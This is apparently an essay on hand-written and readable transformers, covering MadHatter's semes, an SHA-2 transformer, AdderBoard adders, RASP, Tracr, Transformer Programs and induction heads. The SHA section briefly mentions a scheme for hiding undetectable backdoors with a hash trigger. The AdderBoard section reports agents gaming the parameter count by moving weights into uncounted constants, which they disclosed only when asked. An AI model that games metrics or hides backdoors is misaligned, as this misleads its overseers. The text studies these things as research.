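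MadHatter, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to do the same for language. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* names each axis of the model's vector space. These names, called "semes", work much like variable names in a program. The word "cat" becomes `+cat +sg +noun`, which has a 1 on the axes for cat, singular and noun. A weight matrix becomes a list of rules such as `noun>licensed`, which turns any amount of "noun" in the input into the same amount of "licensed" in the output.

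One of these heads checks that an adjective has something to modify, which helps to tell "She saw a red apple" from "She saw a red". Adjectives produce a query that matches the key of nouns, so "red" attends to "apple". The model is an encoder, so a word can attend to later words. "Apple" has the value "licensed", and the head adds this mark to the vector for "red". Words that need no licence attend to markers at the start and end of the sentence, which have a value of zero. A later layer can then reject any sentence with an unlicensed adjective.

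In the second sentence "red" matches nothing, and MadHatter reports that it receives no mark, but by the numbers in the post it should receive a third of a mark. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a word that matches nothing spreads its attention evenly over all six tokens, including the two markers. Two of the six, "saw" and "red" itself, have the value "licensed". The full rule also directs each word towards the next position, which would probably fix the problem, but MadHatter leaves that part out of the example as unnecessary. Even in a hand-built model, a readable description can differ from what the weights compute, and a reader who accepts the description could easily miss the difference.

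A commenter found a similar problem in MadHatter's notation for MLP layers. The example gave the neurons in the middle of the layer the same names as the input axes, although the neurons represented something else. MadHatter agreed that the two spaces need not share meanings, and added that the middle of an MLP layer usually has about four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so there aren't enough axis names for all the neurons. MadHatter sometimes uses labels like `x1` and `x2` for them instead.

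With this method MadHatter built an English-to-French translator for about 150 sentences, a grammar checker for a couple of hundred, and a sentiment scorer. The grammar checker takes 1,800 lines. The sentiment scorer is a recurrent network, an older design without attention, and MadHatter tested it on 14 sentences. MadHatter calls the tasks "very crude versions" of real ones and cautions against trusting the accuracy figures, because a programmer who sees the network fail on a sentence can add a rule for it, so the network will do unusually well on sentences the programmer has already seen. Matching a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years.

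Another commenter doubted that more work would help. Researchers spent decades trying to process language with hand-written rules, and most concluded that a system has to learn at least partly from data. Putting the rules into a transformer's weights does not remove that difficulty. MadHatter's networks show that a transformer can apply some grammar rules that people can read, but they are little evidence that anyone could write a whole language model by hand.

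### A hash function inside a transformer

Writing weights by hand works better for exact algorithms than for language. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes how to build a transformer that computes SHA-2, a standard family of cryptographic hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short fingerprint. The project began with a scheme for hiding undetectable backdoors in transformers, which needed a component to compute a strong hash. A compiler called Tracr became numerically unstable on sequences longer than about 400 tokens, but SHA-2 works on blocks of 512 bits.

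The design uses the residual stream as a computer's memory. Some dimensions hold the input, and groups of other dimensions act as "registers" for intermediate results. SHA-2 needs five operations on sequences of bits: shift, rotation, AND, XOR and addition.

An attention layer shifts a sequence by copying the contents of each position's neighbour. Each position carries the sine and cosine of an angle that changes by a thousandth of a turn per step. The query matrix rotates this angle by one step to match the neighbouring position, and multiplying by a huge number makes the softmax select that position alone. The layer turns "cafebeef" into "afebeeff", repeating the last letter because the last position has no neighbour to copy from. When the sequence consists of bits, the design clears the leftover value by applying AND to the result and a fixed pattern with a 0 in the affected place.

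AND itself needs an MLP neuron that adds two bits and subtracts one:

$$r = \max(0,\; y_1 + y_2 - 1)$$

The result is 1 only if both bits are 1. The first version of the design uses separate slots to mark a 0 and a 1, so a second MLP layer fills in the zeros. On the test inputs 1101011 and 1010111, the two layers correctly produce 1000011.

Each of these steps is as clear as the head that continues "aabaab". But a person who knew all of them still could not predict the hash of a given input, because cryptographers design hash functions so that the only practical way to find the output is to calculate it. A person could therefore understand every weight and still fail de Regt and Dieks's test for the model as a whole. Similarly, if the backdoor opened only for inputs with a particular hash, someone reading the weights could see that a trigger existed but be unable to find an input that set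 it off.

### Whether the smallest model is the easiest to understand

Very small models should be easy to explain if long explanations are the problem. AdderBoard, an online contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, has produced some of the smallest. Entrants build a transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, using as few parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) as possible. The model must generate the answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code must not contain logic specific to addition. A number that the model uses in several places counts once, and fixed sine-wave position codes don't count.

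Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent produced a five-parameter design in October 2026. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, took eight minutes and cost $1.05. The design has one attention layer with two heads. The heads' position code repeats every 11 positions, which would line up corresponding digits if the two numbers have ten digits each and one symbol between them.

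The model does not store the carry anywhere. According to Ganesan, the carry arises only because the model reads back the digits it has already written. One way for this to work is to write the units digit first. Suppose that the previous column contained the digits $x$ and $y$, and the model wrote $z$ below them. Then

$$x + y - z = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ or } -1 & \text{if the column produced no carry} \\ 10 \text{ or } 9 & \text{if it did} \end{cases}$$

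For example, 7 + 5 = 12 puts a 2 in the answer, and subtracting that 2 from 12 leaves 10. A gate that switches on between 0 and 9 can therefore recover the carry from three visible digits. The carry gate in the agent's design is a sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

The contest's checking program tested the model on 10 edge cases and 10,000 random sums with each of three random seeds, and the model got them all right. This is strong evidence that the model adds correctly, but it isn't a proof, since there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of 10-digit numbers.

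In the next session, agents claimed to have reached one parameter within two and a half minutes. They had rewritten four of the weights as constants in the Python code, which the counter did not include. When asked about risks for a reviewer, they disclosed the loophole, and stricter counting restored the total to five. The trick left the calculation unchanged, so a parameter count depends partly on where the programmer stores the numbers. The count also leaves out the architecture and position code, which contain much of what a reader needs to know about a five-parameter adder.

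Making a model smaller can also make it harder to understand. Vogel's model has 344 weights, but only 26 are nonzero, and 24 of those have one use each. The other two are in the embedding table, which also produces the output scores. AdderBoard entrants save parameters by using the same number for several purposes. In *MicroAdder* (2026), Zarechnev describes an adder with 57 parameters, all of them trained, that uses one small matrix to produce the attention head's values, form the second half of the MLP layer and help compute the output scores. Anyone who wants to know what a weight in that matrix does has to follow all three uses.

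Zarechnev, who wrote the report with Claude, gives two incompatible accounts of how the trained model handles carries. According to the introduction, such a model cannot pass carries along through its earlier outputs and must compute them from the input digits. According to a later passage, the 57-parameter version does pass them along through its outputs. The documentation therefore does not settle how the model works, even though the parameters would fit on an index card and anyone can run it.

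A larger adder can be easier to understand. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, trained a network whose first layer has weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, recognisable as place values. The weights are also similar for the two digits being added, as they should be. Liu admits that the design "might be a bit cheating" because it fits the task so closely. The weights are legible mostly because Liu chose an architecture in which the obvious method was easy to learn.

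### What training finds instead

One objection to all of these hand-built models is that they show what a transformer can compute, while interpretability researchers want to know what training makes it compute. AdderBoard's rules treat hand-coding a solution and training one as separate achievements. Papailiopoulos describes a hand-coded entry as a proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find that solution. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded model on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62.

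Zarechnev calls this difference the "discoverability gap". He put it at about 1.4 times by comparing his 57-parameter model with hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters. Measured against the five-parameter design, the gap is more than 11 times. Whether training finds a correct adder also depends on the data. For a slightly larger version of the model, only about one random starting point in ten led to a correct adder. After Zarechnev included many more sums with long chains of carries, all three starting points he tried succeeded.

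Training can also produce a different solution from the hand-written one even when it could have produced the same one. In the comments on *Teaser*, MadHatter's earlier post about the project, one reader described writing the weights of a network that had to move around a simple grid. The hand-written network always chose the best move, but gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm for the same task. This was partly because of how training measured error. The reader had only needed the best move to score highest, and often left the scores for different moves very close together. In training, separating the scores reduced the error, even though it didn't change which move the network chose.

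This is one informal report about a network that was not a transformer, but the "aabaab" example shows how easily the same thing could happen. If every training text started at the beginning of the cycle, a network could ignore the letters and learn which letter follows each position, such as "a" after the first and "b" after the second. It would fit the training texts better than the hand-built model, which wrongly predicts "b" after the opening "a", but it would fail as soon as a text began elsewhere in the cycle. Someone who had read only the hand-written weights would have no reason to expect this.

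*Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyses a one-layer transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers. The model processes the digits in parallel streams and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. People add by applying one rule to every column, and a programmer would probably write the weights to do the same. Researchers can use a hand-built adder to decide what to look for in a trained one, such as a carry signal, but they need to examine the trained weights to find out whether it is there. The reader who commented on *Teaser* made the same point to MadHatter.

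### Agents that write weights

Writing weights by hand is so slow that few people have tried it for anything larger than a toy model. In 2026 researchers began giving the work to AI agents. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave Claude Code access to the weights of small open language models and asked it to add abilities they lacked. The agent could run the model on only 50 batches of prompts, and it could not use gradient descent or fit weights to the answers. It added new attention heads and neurons to the existing layers, behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless the prompt has a particular form.

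In one experiment, the agent wrote addition into two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It could test the model on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten attempts produced a model that answered every test problem correctly at every length up to 30 digits. After light retraining by a standard method with the same amount of training data, the larger model answered 13% of problems correctly at 13 to 20 digits and none beyond that.

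One of these additions consists of 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. One head checks that the word "Reply" appears where the prompt's template should have it. Other heads measure how long the numbers are, and the next layer uses that length to fetch the two digits for the current column. Two more layers work out which columns produce or pass on a carry, and the last layer raises the score of the correct digit. The agent designed the addition algorithm, but it had to study the trained model's weights and activations to learn how the model marks the positions of digits. The algorithm's success beyond 12 digits is evidence that the agent understood this part of the trained network correctly.

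In its reports, the agent also warns that the carry can fail across a run of five to eight columns in which each pair of digits adds up to 9, with the exact length depending on the attempt. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a given set of five columns will all do so only once in 100,000 sums. The test problems never exposed this weakness. Someone who knows how the circuit works can construct a sum that will probably make it fail, which they could not do from a perfect test score alone.

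Rivadeneira Quintero tested what these circuits do much more thoroughly than whether anyone can read them. An audit traced every weight back to the code that produced it and found that a small numerical search had set some of the constants in 21 of 55 cases. Rivadeneira Quintero left comparing the finished circuits with the agent's descriptions for future work. The ten addition circuits range from 248 to 6,358 neurons, so an explanation of one may not apply to another.

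Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, made legibility an explicit goal. Their agent writes small transformers for tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, along with models that predict brain activity. They report that language models audited the results and confirmed that they are interpretable. Intelligibility in de Regt's sense depends on the user, so these audits show only that a language model can follow the weights. Showing that people can follow them would require a test with people.

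### Replacing parts of a trained model with rules

In the discussion of *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, MadHatter suggested connecting hand-written weights with trained ones by starting with a strong trained transformer, identifying rules it already uses, and replacing the parts that implement them with legible versions. MadHatter expected this to be very difficult, but the method would answer the main objection to hand-built models, because a rule that did not match the trained part should make the model worse.

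Olah's hand-written curve detectors were an early attempt to write weights by hand in image recognition. A commenter on the post notes that removing the original neurons lowered the network's accuracy, and that the hand-written ones recovered about 60% of that drop. They captured much of what the neurons contributed, but the explanation behind them missed a substantial part.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did something similar for attention heads in GPT-2 and two larger models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They gave a language model a summary of where each head attends and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They kept the programs that best predicted the patterns on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of all three models, and the typical overlap between the real and predicted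 patterns reached 70% on a collection of simple stories.

When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average, and the models still did well on several question-answering tests. This is better evidence about trained transformers than any model written from scratch, since the programs had to work inside networks whose weights came from training. However, the programs describe only where a head copies from, so a person could read every one and still not know what information the heads pass on or what later layers do with it.

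## Transformers built from readable programs, or turned back into them

Hayes and colleagues wrote programs for single attention heads, but *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) had already proposed a way to write programs for whole transformers. Its programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), contains only operations that a transformer's layers can carry out, so a working program is also a plan for a network. Other researchers have since built a compiler that turns such programs into weights, and have trained special transformers that they can convert back into code. Olah's comparison of networks to software suggests that such code could describe a network intelligibly.

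### A language with a transformer's limits

Almost everything in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per token. Operations that change each entry separately, such as adding 1 to it, correspond to an MLP layer. Two other operations move information between positions. `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, much like the attention pattern of a head. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the marked positions, as a head averages its value vectors. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

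Suppose a transformer has to report how often each token occurs in its input, so that "aba" gives 2, 1, 2. If every input begins with a special start token, written §, the program takes two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok, assume_bos=True)
```

The first line marks, for each position, all the positions with the same token. The second counts the marks. Counting is awkward for an attention head, because its weights always add up to one. If it averaged a 1 from each matching position, it would output 1 however many matches there were. Weiss and colleagues get around this by making every position attend to § as well. The value at § is 1 and all the other values are 0, so if $w$ positions match, the head outputs

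$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

and an MLP layer recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. For "§aba" the calculation is:

| Token | Attention weights on §, a, b, a | Head output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The first line of the program therefore determines the head's query and key matrices, and the second determines its value and output matrices and the MLP layer. The first "a" attends to a later "a", which only an encoder can do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a version of RASP for decoders, in which each position can select only itself and earlier positions. In that version, the same two lines would count how often a token has occurred so far.

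Without a start token, this program's counting trick needs a second head to correct for whatever token comes first, which suggests that trained transformers will also do worse with only one head. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this version of the task. With two heads, they got 99.9% of the output right on average, and with one head 91.9%.

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, including sorting, reversing and matching brackets, and trained transformers of the size each program called for. On seven of the tasks, the best transformer exceeded 99.5% accuracy. Removing a layer usually lowered accuracy, and on reversing the average fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, but on sorting it made almost no difference. The sorting program uses two layers because it compares every token with every other and then moves each to its place. The smaller network seems to have used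 the fact that there were only 100 possible symbols, which let it count how often each one occurred and work out the sorted list from the counts.

A RASP program can be correct, short and easy to follow without describing what a network learned. For counting with a start token, the trained attention pattern closely resembled the program's. For reversing, one head's pattern matched the program's and another's did not. Weiss and colleagues got closer matches on harder tasks by also rewarding the network for copying the program's attention patterns, but those matches show only that a transformer can run the program.

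### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a program needs, but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces them. Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates each operation into an attention block or an MLP block, and arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and fills in the weight matrices.

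One of their examples is a three-line program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a variable named `is_x`, and one holds the answer. An MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x", and the next attention layer averages these values. Since every dimension has a label, a reader can print the residual stream after each layer and see when each variable is computed.

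Lindner and colleagues compare ordinary interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. A compiled model provides that shape, because researchers can compare a method's findings with the program the model was compiled from.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. In the model above, a probe for "this token is x" would succeed before the first layer, because the input already has a dimension for "x". After the MLP layer, two dimensions contain the same information, but the next attention layer reads only `is_x`. A probe would succeed equally well on either, so its success would not reveal which one the model uses. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues have since used Tracr to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically.

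### Whether the answer key is too easy

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, every variable has its own dimensions, and Tracr leaves out layer normalization. RASP's selections are all-or-nothing, whereas heads in language models often spread their attention unevenly and raise or lower the probabilities of many tokens at once. A method that reads one dimension at a time could do well on a compiled model and fail on a language model, where features overlap. Lindner and colleagues accept this limitation and regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have, so a method that fails on a compiled model might still work on a trained one.

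They responded by making the compiled models less tidy. They used gradient descent to learn a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the original layer weights fixed. They trained the matrix so that the compressed model would match both the original's output and its activations at every layer. The model that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight dimensions, it dropped the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the task does not need, and mostly kept separate dimensions for the important variables. Less important variables, such as the token's position, shared dimensions, an example of superposition in a model whose features the researchers already knew.

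Compression worked less well for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its activations and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a match. The original has a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the program was still behaviourally faithful but no longer explanatorily faithful. When gradient descent can change how a model represents its variables, researchers have to check whether the original program still explains the model.

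The semi-realistic transformers in InterpBench, a later benchmark, instead get their weights from training, which also pushes their internal variables to follow a known circuit. This addresses much of the complaint about tidiness, but the circuit is a reliable standard for judging a method only to the extent that the finished network matches it. In both cases a person still chose the algorithm, so a good score cannot show that a method would recognise an algorithm nobody had thought of.

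### Training networks that convert back into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen went in the opposite direction in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They restricted a transformer so tightly that software can rewrite the trained network as Python. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes how these "Transformer Programs" work. The residual stream consists of separate variables, each either a category or a number. An attention head uses a learned matching rule to copy a category from one position or to add up numbers from several. An MLP is a lookup table that takes a few variables and returns a category.

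Gradient descent cannot choose directly between discrete options, such as which variable a head should read, so the head starts by reading a weighted mixture of all the candidates. As training continues, a setting called the temperature falls and the weights concentrate on one candidate. At the end, the software keeps only the candidate with the largest weight.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter programs, with formulas instead of lookup tables. In their Discrete Transformer, each variable in the residual stream is an ordinary number, each head copies one number from the current or an earlier position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. After training, they check whether each head always looks back a fixed distance, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they search for a short formula that fits its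 inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the network's output to assemble the program.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 29 tasks, ranging from bit operations to the motion of a spring. They measured the programs' accuracy on the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and it was 1.00 on 20 of them. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, reached 1.00 on 21. The Discrete Transformer's scores on the other four were 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on dividing a binary number by three, and 0.02 on simulating a magnetic force. The researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate on an arbitrary task would probably be lower.

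They also varied the size of the network on three simple tasks, with three training runs for each size. Every run succeeded once the network had the parts the task required. The programs were 22 to 124 lines long, and their length depended heavily on the network. A program that adds the current number to the previous one took 22 lines in some small networks and 123 in a large one. In larger networks, several heads often learn to fetch the same number. A penalty on the output weights removed much of this duplication and cut one version of the program from 78 lines to 22.

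A short program can still be hard to read. One of the tasks is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If $c$ is the current bit and $p$ the previous one, the extracted program amounts to

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(c - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,c + 0.17\,p$$

Few people would recognise the rule in this formula, so simplifying it helps the reader as much as extracting it. Algebra software reduces it to $y = c + p - 2cp$, which is much easier to check. The result is 0 when $c$ and $p$ are both 0 or both 1, and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

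Clear code can reveal a limitation that a test score would hide. The program for a running total adds the latest number in the sequence to the one nine positions earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained it on lists of ten numbers, where the next number to add is apparently always nine positions back. A reader can therefore work out, without running the program, that it should go wrong on a list of twelve.

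### A perfect score and a wrong program

Lee and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in Transformer Programs. Earlier studies had scored the programs by how many individual output tokens they got right. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right. They then changed the training for several tasks, mostly by adding examples of rare or difficult cases. The results for the best models on four of the tasks were:

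| Task | Output tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers correct after the changes | Errors still found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each token | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | Yes |

The later test for frequency ranking contained more ties, so its two scores for whole answers are not strictly comparable. Accuracy is still clearly lower on whole answers than on individual tokens. For example, a program that gets three quarters of the digits right hardly ever adds two numbers correctly.

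The counting program could still give wrong answers, even though it had a perfect score on both measures from the start. Lee and colleagues used a solver, software that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a given rule, and found that an input of seven 4s made the program answer six at every position. The code shows that the program counted the seven 4s correctly, but its last step had to choose from a list of answers that ended at six, because no training example had needed a seven.

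For a second model of the same size, they tried all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, about one in 8,000, which a random test could easily miss. They retrained the model from five random starting points with more examples of high counts, and all five versions answered every input correctly. Reading the code had led to this repair, but it had not explained everything, because in 36 of the 42 errors the highest count was six, which was already on the list of answers.

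The program for ranking tokens by frequency was much harder to understand. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position through the code. Before the program used one particular count, the correct token, 3, had a score of 15.894 and the wrong token, 4, had 15.797. The count was correct, but the program used it to subtract 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, which left 4 with the higher score. After they changed the training, a new program answered 4, 1, 1, again because it misused a correct count.

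They had explained two wrong answers without finding out how either program ranks tokens in general. Each program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. A count can affect the answer directly and also pass into later lookup tables, so reading the components one at a time does not show how they work together. Critics make nearly the same complaint about catalogues of neurons, although here each component is readable on its own.

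### How long a readable program may be

The hand-written RASP program for the same ranking task has eight lines, plus a few short helper functions for counting and sorting. Since the task has a simple solution, the learned programs are long because of how they solve it, or fail to solve it. A long program can still be intelligible if its parts are separate enough to understand one at a time, as Olah requires of an explanation. The 2,000-line ranking programs don't meet this condition, though several of Zhang and colleagues' 22-line programs do.

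Variable names also affect how easy a program is to understand. A programmer who names a RASP variable `is_x` has already decided what it means, and Tracr only assigns it a place in the network. A learned variable has a name like `num_attn_0_5_outputs`, which identifies the layer and head that produced it but not what it represents. More people can read Python than a matrix of attention weights, so by de Regt's test the conversion makes these networks intelligible to more people. But a reader who can follow each line may still be unable to predict what a 2,000-line program will do.

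Forcing a network into this form also makes it less accurate. One of Lee and colleagues' addition models gave the right answer 90.5% of the time while it could still use mixtures, but the program they extracted from it at that point was right 14.2% of the time. After the rest of training gradually sharpened the model's choices, its accuracy was 56.1%. All five of their models for another counting task exceeded 99.8% early in training, but only one stayed that accurate to the end, and the worst fell to 32%.

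Some computations also become bulky. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program for this architecture by hand, and its lookup table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the input length and $V$ the number of different symbols. With eight positions and six symbols, the table already has about 260,000 entries. They do not claim this is the smallest possible solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off in the Discrete Transformer, which may need more layers as its inputs get longer.

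The extracted programs describe networks that learned from data, which is an advantage over compiled ones, but the restrictions on those networks strongly influence what they learn. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, it switched from calculating the answer to copying it with an attention head. Both programs are correct, but neither is evidence of how an ordinary transformer does the task.

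The approach also may not extend far beyond tasks like these. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody can write one in any programming language. Training could in principle find a program that no person could write, but the 2,000-line ranking programs suggest that people would struggle to read it. Checking it by machine would also be difficult. For one of Lee and colleagues' small programs, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs of seven tokens, including the start token. With eight tokens, it had not finished after eight hours.

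## Attention-only transformers and the induction head

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer are readable because researchers restricted what training could produce. Elhage and colleagues instead trained fairly ordinary transformers on language and looked for a more readable way to write the calculations those models perform. However, they left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Without MLP layers, and ignoring layer normalization, the softmax is the only step that isn't a multiplication or an addition, so ordinary algebra can rearrange almost all of the calculation.

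### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

The simplest case is a model with no layers at all, which applies only the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U W_E\, t$$

Here $t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the current token's place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the product $W_U W_E$ is a 50,000-by-50,000 table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The model uses only the current token, so the best it can do is store how often the second token in each pair follows the first. For example, "Obama" should get a high score after "Barack".

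Adding one layer of attention heads adds one term for each head $h$. The scores at position $i$ become

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j$$

The first term is the table of word pairs again. Each of the others follows a path from a token at position $j$, through one head, to the output. Elhage and colleagues call the product in brackets the OV circuit, after the output and value matrices. It is another table of token pairs, and its entries give the effect of attending to one token on the score of every possible next token. The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the scores

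$$t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_E\right) t_j$$

which leave out the scaling and the effect of position. The product in these brackets is the QK circuit, after the query and key matrices, and its entries give how strongly each current token looks for each earlier one.

Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first can be some distance before the other two. One of these patterns compensates for the way the vocabulary splits words. "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but without the space, at the start of a paragraph, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". Another skip-trigram starts with "Israel", continues later with "K" and predicts "nes", which a reader can understand only by knowing that Israel's parliament is the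 Knesset.

Most of the heads mainly copy. To detect copying, Elhage and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that attending to a group of tokens raises the scores of tokens in the same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, although they warn that a table can have positive eigenvalues even when attending to some tokens lowers those tokens' own scores.

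The tables also expose mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind. A person can predict them from the tables without running the model, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks require of an intelligible theory.

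This does not mean that a person can understand the whole model. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 25 of these tables, with a total of about 62 billion entries. If its residual stream has 768 dimensions, the original matrices contain only about 80 million numbers, so the tables are more meaningful but nearly 800 times larger. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database and what it means to query it. They see no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but the tables contain far too much to hold in mind.

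### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose the text so far is "§ A B C A", where § is a start token. A sensible guess for the next token is "B", which followed "A" last time. A one-layer model can learn this for particular pairs of tokens, but not as a general rule. For the general rule, an attention head would have to attend to "B" because "A" precedes it, but the score a first-layer head gives a position depends only on the token there, the current token and their positions.

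Two-layer models get around this by using a head in each layer. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. In the second layer, an induction head makes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. With made-up but plausible scores, the second "A" distributes its attention like this:

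| Position | Token | Previous token, as recorded by the first head | Score in the second head | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | § | none | 5 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | § | 0 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | B | A | 10 | 0.993 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | under 0.001 |

The induction head then copies "B" through its OV circuit, which raises the score of "B" as the next token. If the last token were "D", which has not appeared before, nothing would match and about 97% of the attention would go to the start token, §. Trained induction heads also attend mainly to the start token when they find no match, and copy almost nothing from it.

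In the algebra, the match appears as one extra term in the second head's attention score. Writing $p$ for the previous-token head, the term is

$$t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, W_E\right) t_{j-1}$$

The last factor is $t_{j-1}$ rather than $t_j$, so the head compares the current token with the one before position $j$. For an induction head, this table should have large entries where the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the second head makes its keys from the output of the first. A head can also use earlier heads' output in its queries or values. When it uses an earlier head's output in its values, the two heads together act like one extra head, but removing all such combinations barely affected the two-layer model.

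Induction heads should work on any repeated text, even nonsense. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended to the predicted positions, even though ordinary word statistics could not have helped. The eigenvalues of the matching and copying tables were also strongly positive for every induction head, as the explanation requires.

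The explanation was still slightly too simple. Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they could match more than one token of context.

In a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported how much the simple version leaves out. He replaced the attention patterns of heads in similar two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the damage with that from removing the heads. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches, or else to the first token, preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The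 rule is therefore a good description of the induction head, but about a quarter of what the head's attention contributes remains unexplained.

### Paths instead of parts

A single entry in a key matrix means little because the residual stream has no natural coordinates. A path that starts and ends at tokens is easier to interpret because a person already knows what the tokens are. The algebra that describes these paths therefore answers part of the complaint that interpretability researchers merely catalogue components. For example, the previous-token head looks trivial on its own, and its role becomes clear only when a researcher follows its output into the next layer.

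But the number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, there are 169 paths from a token to the output. One goes through no heads, 24 go through one and 144 go through two. Those 144 have little effect, which makes this model much easier to explain. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the same count gives about 23 trillion paths, even without its MLP layers. Researchers can use paths to explain a larger model only if a small share of them accounts for most of its behavior.

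### Why skip-trigrams are not enough

Critics have objected that even one-layer models are not simply collections of skip-trigrams. They use a task in which a model reads three letters and must predict the fourth. The only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The answer depends on the combination of the first two letters, and either letter alone leaves T and F equally likely.

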